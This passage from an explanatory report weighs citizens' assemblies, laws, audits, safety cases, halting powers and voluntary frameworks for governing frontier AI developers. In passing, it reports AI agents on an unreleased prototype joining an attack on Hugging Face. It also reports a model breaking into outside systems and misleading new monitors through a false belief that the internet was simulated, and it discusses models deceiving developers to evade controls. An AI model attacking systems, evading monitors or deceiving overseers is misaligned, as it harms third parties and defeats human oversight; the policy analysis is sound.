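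A citizens' assembly could not provide all of that assurance. Inspectors would still have to find out whether a data center on another continent is secretly training a model. The assembly's thousand members, chosen by lot, could decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the inspectors' evidence is convincing. This would help only if governments found ordinary people more believable than experts, which nobody has tested on a question of this importance.

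Choosing the members would also be contentious. If 1,000 seats followed population, Americans would get about 40 and Chinese citizens about 170, although companies in those two countries build most frontier models. Members from authoritarian countries might be afraid to contradict their governments, and rivals would then doubt that those members were independent.

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a process for writing a global constitution for AI, in three tiers:

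1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months, broken down by region so that disagreements stay visible.
2. People from around the world deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Countries and regions hold assemblies, ideally with referendums. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier drafts.

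Landemore would prefer to start with the in-person assemblies but fears there isn't time. If AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect, the world would at least have the draft from the first tier.

No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and campaigners invoke the declaration, and states that ignore it lose some of their reputation. She also expects holdouts to lose access to joint safety research and favorable deals on chips. Those penalties would work only if the countries that control the chips and the research imposed them. The United States, which controls a great deal of both, is one of the countries the constitution would most need to restrain.

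The quick first tier would also rely on the companies whose power the September proposal is meant to limit, since they would own the chatbots that asked the questions and the models that summarized the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society. Landemore suggests having several models argue with one another, to create a record of their disagreements, and having the United Nations convene the final assembly. These steps would help, but a handful of labs would still control the models in the first round, and the UN's members are national governments.

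### What the companies have tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input into technology, collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic then trained a model on them. In some areas this model's outputs were less biased than those of the standard model, whose principles Anthropic's staff had written. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. It is one experiment, but it went further than most because the participants' answers changed how a model behaved.

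Anthropic did not make the experiment its normal practice. It published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a few outside experts, but not from the public.

OpenAI's "democratic inputs" program, also from 2023, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for gathering public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the program, writes that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project also surveyed about 1,000 Americans and held a roundtable that year. Tang's main takeaway was that people did not want OpenAI quietly adjusting one model for everyone and wanted it to be more accountable to its users.

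Meta has run the largest deliberations. In 2022, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in its virtual-reality platform. Two forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. Participants discussed how open chatbots should be with users, how to handle cultural differences and how long to keep data. These forums show that thousands of strangers from different countries can deliberate online. However, Meta chose the topics, which did not include how fast it should develop AI.

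More recent exercises have reached more people but given them a smaller role. In one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The interviews left out everyone who doesn't use Claude, including people who avoid AI because they dislike it. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, a series of surveys about AI in many countries, can reach beyond one company's customers, but developers don't have to act on the answers.

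People can also give direct input by reporting problems. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system like the one for reporting vaccine side effects. Anyone affected by an AI product could report a bad experience, the administrator would look for patterns, and certain patterns would trigger action, such as a return to the previous version. Something similar happened informally in April 2025, when users complained online that, after an update, ChatGPT was telling people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after its release.

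Complaints on social media work best for failures that are funny or shocking enough to spread. A formal reporting system could catch failures that get less attention, but Dai and colleagues know of none in mainstream use for AI. Such a system could make released models safer, though the public cannot report on a model that a developer is still testing in private.

### What governments did with public comments

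Governments invite written comments from anyone more often than they convene citizens' assemblies. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations: Australia's in 2023 on responsible AI, the United States' in 2024 on models that anyone can download, and Colombia's on a plan for adopting AI ethically.

Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, or roughly one for every 50,000 Australians, every million Americans and every 700,000 Colombians. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments and 36% of the published Australian ones. In Colombia, 57.5% of comments came from academia, and only one was classified as coming from an individual without an institutional role. Australia also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and eleven smaller roundtables.

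All three governments published background material, but none advertised its consultation widely. Aaronson and Moreno found that officials did not seem responsive to the comments and gave people no way to learn how their views had affected the policy. They recommend wider publicity, regular online town halls and more effort to reach underrepresented groups.

A consultation can be useful even if few people respond. Officials often want information and arguments, and one engineer who spots a mistake in a draft rule can be more helpful than 10,000 people who agree with it. But comments from a few hundred self-selected people can't show what the public wants. If officials don't explain what they did with the comments, people have little reason to send any next time.

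### How much power the participants had

Bachmann and colleagues describe the Democracy Levels framework, which grades participation in AI from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. Aaronson and Moreno use a similar scale from the International Association for Public Participation. It has five levels:

- **Inform:** the public gets balanced information.
- **Consult:** the public gives feedback.
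- **Involve:** organizers work with the public throughout and make sure its concerns are reflected in the options.
- **Collaborate:** the public helps to develop the options and choose between them.
- **Empower:** the public makes the final decision.

The grades below are rough judgments, based on what the organizers did with the results.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
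| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | Collaborate on a test model |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams | Ways to gather public views | Consult at most |
| Meta's forums, 2022 to 2024 | Nearly 6,500, then over 1,000 each time | Virtual reality and chatbots | Consult |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users | Uses of AI and hopes for it | Consult |
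| Three government consultations | 73 to 510 comments each | National AI policy | Consult |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 people | Scam ads | Collaborate |

None of these exercises let the public make a final decision. The largest were among those that gave participants the least influence, because interviewing 81,000 people is much easier than sharing power with them.

What the public gets to decide matters as much as how much influence it has. Bachmann and colleagues list stages at which the public could have a say after the decision whether to build an AI system at all (see section 6), including which data to collect, how to label it, what kind of model to use and what to reward in training. Most people can't choose a model's architecture, but they may care about how it affects energy use or how well anyone can explain the model's outputs. The company exercises mostly dealt with the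 behavior of chatbots, and none let the public decide whether to train a stronger model. Yet OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says that choices about the pace of AI should be made "through democratic processes".

### Newer assemblies and plans for stronger ones

Taiwan has continued to hold assemblies since 2024. Tang says the digital ministry now holds one for every category of AI risk and invites people harmed by that kind of system. This gives more influence to those with the most at stake but makes the members less representative of the population.

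Other projects are at an earlier stage. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organizers were setting up a permanent global assembly, which would begin with climate change. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The University of Edinburgh held a one-day discussion among 99 people from government, health care, finance and other fields, who recommended a citizens' assembly on AI.

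Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a stronger body for the United States, a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI from a pool that included drafts from frontier labs. The council would have real power to select but could not write its own text, so if every draft allowed developers to train stronger models as fast as they liked, it could not choose a slower pace.

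### Speed and cost

Assemblies are slow compared with AI progress. If an assembly took eight months from the lottery to the final report, the length of software tasks that models can complete would quadruple in that time, at the rate METR measured (see section 4).

Technology can shorten the process a little. Tang says that AI combined the ideas from Taiwan's 45 rooms, a job that usually takes human facilitators a week. But people still need time to learn and change their minds, and DemocracyNext sees part of the purpose as slowing things down just enough to reach a legitimate decision.

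A better solution is to keep assemblies out of urgent decisions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post from August 2026, suggests that an assembly set limits in advance and that officials respond quickly to emergencies within them. Another assembly could later review whether the officials had acted legitimately. For example, the first assembly might bar developers from testing a model's hacking abilities until an inspector confirms that the test environment is sealed. Officials could apply that rule to a model that did not exist when the assembly met.

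An assembly can also meet too early. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as important and climate change as a long-term problem. Politicians could have cited its conclusions for decades. The post also predicts that AI safety would not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries unless organizers raised it. Holding new assemblies regularly would reduce the problem of outdated conclusions, but organizers who raise AI safety risk steering the members.

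Cost is a weaker objection. Suppose a global assembly paid 1,000 members $30 an hour for 100 hours, or $3 million in total, and spent another $30 million on travel, interpreters and staff. On these invented figures, it would cost $33 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. Landemore's full plan, with assemblies in every country, would cost far more, but governments could still afford it if they thought the result was worth having.

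### Who runs the process and who has to obey it

Organizers can influence the result even when a fair lottery selects the members. They choose the question, the experts and the reading material, and they decide how to summarize what the members say. In the proposal for an American council, AI experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials, so the companies would help teach the people judging them. Organizers can limit this influence by publishing all the material, giving critics of the industry an equal part in preparing it, and letting members call their own witnesses and change the question. An assembly that a developer pays for and runs will still struggle to convince people that it was free to recommend a halt.

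The more serious objection is that these schemes lack authority. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post by a critic of such schemes, points out that OpenAI's results would not be binding unless the company later decided that they were. The critic sees real democracy as a struggle over power and resources, which good institutions can moderate but cannot replace with disinterested discussion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly argues that research should pay less attention to temporary groups chosen by lot and more to enduring democratic publics. A trade union or campaign group can keep up pressure for years after an assembly has disbanded.

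Assemblies and lasting organizations can work together, as they did in Ireland, where campaigners still had to win the referendums that followed. An assembly can offer a compromise that politicians were afraid to propose, and organized groups can make it politically damaging to ignore. But this approach requires a government able to act on the result, which a global assembly would not have.

Making an assembly's decisions binding would raise a different problem. Austin wants AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable. A well-run assembly can be representative and transparent, but voters can't remove members who make bad decisions. Because members spend weeks studying the evidence, they may also reach conclusions that most people would reject. Their study makes their advice more valuable, but it is a weak basis for imposing their decisions on people who never took part.

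A legislature could give an assembly more influence without giving up its own authority by promising beforehand to vote on every recommendation within, say, six months, and to publish its reasons for rejecting any. Voters could then hold their representatives responsible for the decisions, and assembly members would know that the legislature had to respond to them.

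## Laws and regulators for frontier developers

A legislature that accepted an assembly's recommendations would still have to turn them into enforceable rules. The legal tools range from requiring developers to publish information to limiting how fast their models may improve. For each tool, lawmakers have to decide when it applies, who judges compliance and what happens after a breach.

Legislatures have mostly chosen the weaker tools so far. In early December 2026, Congress had two serious frontier AI bills and a discussion draft before it, but had passed none of them.

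### Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

Disclosure laws leave every decision with the developer but let outsiders see some of its reasoning. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish, and review every year, a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. All developers covered by the law must publish a transparency report before they release or modify a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

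SB 53 doesn't specify how much risk is too much. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish required documents, makes false statements or ignores its own framework, so it can reduce its chance of a fine by promising less in that framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

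SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so no such deadline would have revealed Anthropic's January break-in before the company found it in August.

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. A model that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone might not count. A federal draft from June 2026 dropped the harm requirement but left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the draft's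 successor, the FRONTIER Act of July, covers both loss of control and this kind of deception. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, helped write both.

Whistleblower protection helps when a developer knows about a problem and doesn't disclose it. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees whose work includes assessing or managing safety risks, and lets them sue over it. An engineer who works only on capability may not be covered, although she could easily be the first to notice a problem.

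None of these rules would reveal how much of its research a developer has handed over to AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a framework that would require developers to disclose this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Risk assessments and outside audits

The European Union's AI Act requires more than disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (see section 1) must test their models and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission's AI Office judges whether they have done enough. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

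An audit brings in a judge from outside the company. Some auditors check whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, and a company with a weak plan can pass that check every year. Others ask whether the plan is good enough. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require both, depending on the developer's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish transparency reports and report incidents.
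- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

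A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The verifier would assess whether precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. By that test, a model worth $100 billion to the world could be acceptable even with a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $50 billion. Many people would not accept that risk. Under this bill, a private firm hired by the developer would apply the test and so decide how much danger the public should accept. Supporters of democratic control want to take that decision away from private firms.

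Any auditor paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest. Safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. A regulator could assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer. The July bill would instead have Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the verifiers were, which would reveal conflicts of interest but not prevent them.

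### Liability

Liability applies once someone has been harmed. The victim sues, and the developer pays damages if it loses in court. Under a fault-based rule, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care with its agents. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the agents caused the damage.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, seems closer to strict liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senate negotiators were working in September on a "duty of care" for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That duty sounds more like fault-based liability.

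Amodei also prefers liability based on fault, but doesn't think complying with an AI law should protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that society needs both liability and regulation. Strict liability would spare judges from working out what reasonable care means in a field where specialists disagree about it, but a careful developer would sometimes pay for an accident it could hardly have prevented.

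### Approval and the safety case

Under licensing, a developer must wait for a regulator's approval. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026 (Targeted News Service carried his announcement). It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and independent verifiers would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

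Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Testing models before internal use would help close the gap that the break-ins of 2026 exposed (see section 1), though a developer might argue that running a test doesn't count as deployment.

PauseAI wants approval to come even earlier, before training. The regulator would then have to judge a model that didn't exist yet, based on the developer's predictions and containment plans.

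A regulator deciding whether to approve an AI model could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Following a checklist was no longer enough, and operators had to show the regulator that they had found and controlled the main hazards. An AI developer would similarly have to show that its model's risk was acceptable, and an unconvinced regulator could refuse approval without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

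Suppose a developer wants to test a model's hacking skills. Its main claim is that the model won't harm outside systems, and it supports this with three smaller claims:

1. The test environment has no connection to the internet.
2. If it does have one by mistake, a monitor will stop any attack.
3. If the monitor fails, the model will recognize that the target is real and leave it alone.

If three safeguards each fail once in 100 tests, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million tests. Anthropic's incidents suggest that failures may not be independent, because the model's mistaken belief that the internet was simulated later misled new monitors too. If the second and third safeguards each fail half the time once the first has failed, all three fail and harm occurs once in 400 tests. A good reviewer would therefore check most carefully whether one mistake could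 defeat several safeguards.

Testing also provides limited evidence. A developer needs about 3,000 independent runs without a harmful action to be 95% confident that the rate of harmful actions is below one in 1,000, and about three million to be confident that it is below one in a million. The result applies outside testing only if the model behaves the same way there, which is increasingly doubtful (see section 4).

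A safety case can also become a formality. After a fire on a British Nimrod military aircraft killed all 14 people on board in 2006, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the plane was safe. Frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to make the same assumption. The method works only if the regulator employs people who can find the flaws in a safety case and is willing to refuse approval when they do.

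### The power to halt

Under a halting power, by contrast, development continues until an official finds a reason to stop it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court.

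The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic's compute alone cost about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a company could treat a single fine as a fairly small cost of carrying on. The bill also makes willful violations a crime, and the prospect of prison would be a stronger deterrent.

The bill sets a high threshold for official action. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage, so an official could have acted only by predicting that something much worse was about to happen. Some dangers also give little warning, and a recall doesn't affect copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

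A law can reduce the government's power to stop a model. The July bill would have made these orders the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who now rely on other powers might have had to meet a stricter test.

### Limits on the growth of capability

The most intrusive tool limits how fast models may improve, whether or not any particular model is dangerous. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address the pace of improvement directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

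A limit on inputs such as compute would be easier to enforce than a limit on capability, which is much harder to measure (see section 4). But a company that finds better algorithms can improve its models without using more compute, so a limit on compute alone would gradually become less effective.

The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

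Some lawmakers want to go further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

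### What is in force and what is proposed

The table compares the main laws and bills as of early December 2026. The thresholds and fines for the FRONTIER Act come from the July version, which Trahan has since revised. The revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

| Law or bill | Status | Trigger | Who judges | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Training above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission's AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; Commission can restrict or recall a model |
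| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | State attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | State attorney general and courts, with a new state AI office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
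| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger spenders | Licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders to halt |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3, 2026 | Planned release of an advanced model | Independent verifiers and the Commerce Department | No release without approval |
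| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Blocked release and civil penalties |

The federal proposals will probably change again. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Its Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

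### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposes that Congress turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national standard and strengthen CAISI. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

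OpenAI's blueprint doesn't give CAISI the power to block releases, which fits awkwardly with its statement that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. A public agency could find a model dangerous, and the developer could publish the finding, explain why it disagreed and release the model anyway. OpenAI argues that a new agency should gain powers only as it becomes able to use them. That is sensible for the first year or two, but the blueprint doesn't give CAISI that power at any later stage either.

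The blueprint would also require companies to report incidents involving "deployed models". Five weeks later, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI prototype took part in the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious incident of the year. The rule might well not have covered it, because the prototype was unreleased. The blueprint does ask for periodic outside assessments of internal use.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework came eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. It proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's and would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed the tests. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable,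 imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic said the draft represented its June framework, but a model could fail a safety test badly without posing an imminent risk of 50 deaths. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after similar criticism from safety advocates, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

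Amodei went much further in his November essay. He wants legislation to include at least risk assessments, outside tests and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit that rules out full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer with a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

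When Häggström criticized Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, he supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow. Over six generations, the longer waits would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much stronger". Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait, rather than with its predecessor.

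### Rules that need tests nobody has

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) marks up OpenAI's blueprint and asks what it would take to make the plan work. Khan finds that the blueprint's most important duties depend on methods and institutions that do not exist yet. Researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", though its rules on evaluations and whistleblowers rely on the term. Khan points out that the government still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring such reports.

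Amodei's plan has the same problem, since someone must define a "much stronger" model and "full" recursive self-improvement. The SAFE AI Act also has it, because it needs a measure of growth in capability. An undefined term can make a law unenforceable, or give officials so much discretion that developers can't tell what is allowed.

Lawmakers have already defined some of the terms, however. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are crude, but a court can apply them after a disaster. For other terms, Congress can state the goal and tell an agency to fill in the details by a deadline. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed 180 days for three such sets of rules. Khan considers transparency rules the quickest to introduce, because the state laws and the companies' own reports provide templates. Khan would add a confidential, unredacted version for the regulator, since a developer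 could otherwise hide almost anything as a trade secret.

Without adequate tests, it is hard to write a rule that bans models above a certain score. This is less of a problem when developers must make a safety case, because poor tests weaken the developer's argument and give the regulator a good reason to refuse approval. Developers would complain that nobody could satisfy such a regulator. They might be right, and a legislature would then have to decide whether to let them build systems whose safety no one can demonstrate.

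The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute threshold by rule but apparently not lower it. If better algorithms allowed developers to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass a new law before the regulator could cover that model.

### Whether federal law should displace state law

Congress can override (preempt) state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration has tried to remove obstacles to AI development, including burdensome regulation, while states have kept passing laws. According to LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed to support it, saying that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had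 motivated her.

Their June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) argued that, in return, the draft would have applied the strongest state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers nationwide. The July FRONTIER Act targeted a narrower set of state duties, those on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and left alone state laws on subjects such as protecting children.

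Supporters of preemption want to avoid a patchwork of different rules, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this was one of the July bill's stated purposes. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The cost argument seems weak for frontier developers. They are few and rich, and if one state requires a report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, they can send both within 72 hours.

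The democratic argument for preemption is better. A California moratorium on self-improving AI would affect research that matters to the whole country, but voters in Texas have no say in Sacramento. A decision by Congress would represent them too. This is a reason for Congress to make the decision itself, but not for it to block California and decide nothing.

Khan warns that a gap could open between the end of state protections and the start of federal ones. Congress can preempt state law on the day a bill passes, but CAISI might need years to develop its tests. SB 53 is already in force, so Californians would lose its protections before anything replaced them. Congress could avoid this by preempting state law on each topic only when the matching federal rule takes effect.

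In September a coalition of advocacy groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to set a strong federal minimum and let states go beyond it. That view has quickly gained support. The Senate draft that month would have overridden state laws, but none of the three proposals from early December would displace stronger state laws. Anthropic's position also shifted, from an October draft that would have preempted some state laws to Amodei's statement in November that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". But Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) points out that the June draft could still conflict with California's new bills if Congress revived it.

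### Whether big developers will write the rules

Regulatory capture can make rules too weak, or strict in ways that mainly hurt smaller rivals. Critics have accused Anthropic of both. Safety advocates thought its leaked draft was too lenient, while David Sacks has said it seeks government intervention to protect its own position. Both accusations could be true, because a company could want rules that require little more than what it already does but that a newcomer would struggle to meet.

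Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" that a startup would reach just as it became a frontier developer. The harm to startups depends on the threshold and on who pays. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with a $10 billion annual budget would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with a $200 million budget would spend 10%. The July FRONTIER Act would mostly spare the smaller company by applying its audit and verifier provisions only to developers with large revenues and at least $1 billion in spending.

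A small company can build a dangerous model, and a generous exemption could leave that model unaudited. Using public money to pay for small developers' audits might be better than exempting them. Licensing is harder to make fair, because a startup that waits six months for approval may run out of money, while an established rival can rely on sales of its existing models.

Influence over the regulator may matter more than the text of the law. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers and others on how to measure recursive self-improvement. Excluding developers would be foolish because they have most of the data and many of the experts, but including them lets them help decide how they are measured. Khan notes that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most. Public notice, a chance for anyone to comment and published reasons for each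 change would make that influence easier to see.

Khan also suggests that the government could run the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier labs. This would avoid relying on private assessors who depend on the companies they judge, but CAISI would have to hire people whom those companies pay extremely well. OpenAI supports flexible hiring and competitive pay for the agency. Congress would have to fund the work every year, including years when nothing had gone wrong.

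## Self-regulation and outside evaluators inside the companies

Congress has not created an agency that could run its own assessments, so for now developers mostly oversee themselves, sometimes with help from outsiders they invite. How much this protects the public depends on whether the overseer can see what the company is doing, speak publicly about it and compel the company to act. It also depends on whether the company can dismiss an overseer it dislikes.

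Amodei compared his proposed evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. American bank supervisors can read a bank's records and order changes, and the bank can't remove them. They can say very little in public, because most of what they learn is confidential by law. This secrecy is tolerable because they can use their legal powers to make the bank change. An overseer without such powers has little except publicity, so limits on what it can publish weaken it much more.

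### Voluntary safety frameworks

In a voluntary safety framework, a developer names a dangerous capability, decides which test results would show that a model has it, and promises safeguards for any model that does. For example, a framework might cover models that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. If tests suggested that a new model could do this, the developer would have to protect it better against theft and filter its outputs. If those safeguards weren't ready, the developer would hold the model back or stop training it.

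Anthropic published the first well-known framework of this kind, its responsible scaling policy, in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. According to Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the central promise of Anthropic's policy was that the company would stop building its models if it believed they had outgrown its ability to control them.

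In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the policy to keep up with its competitors, dropping its promise to stop regardless of what they did. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The argument is coherent, and it fits Anthropic's later view that labs should slow down together. But Anthropic weakened the promise as it had more and more to lose by stopping, which is when such a promise matters most.

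A company's own safety staff can see a great deal, but executives decide what the staff may publish and whether to act on their warnings. California's SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but a developer with a looser framework has a weaker legal duty (see section 9).

### The White House accord

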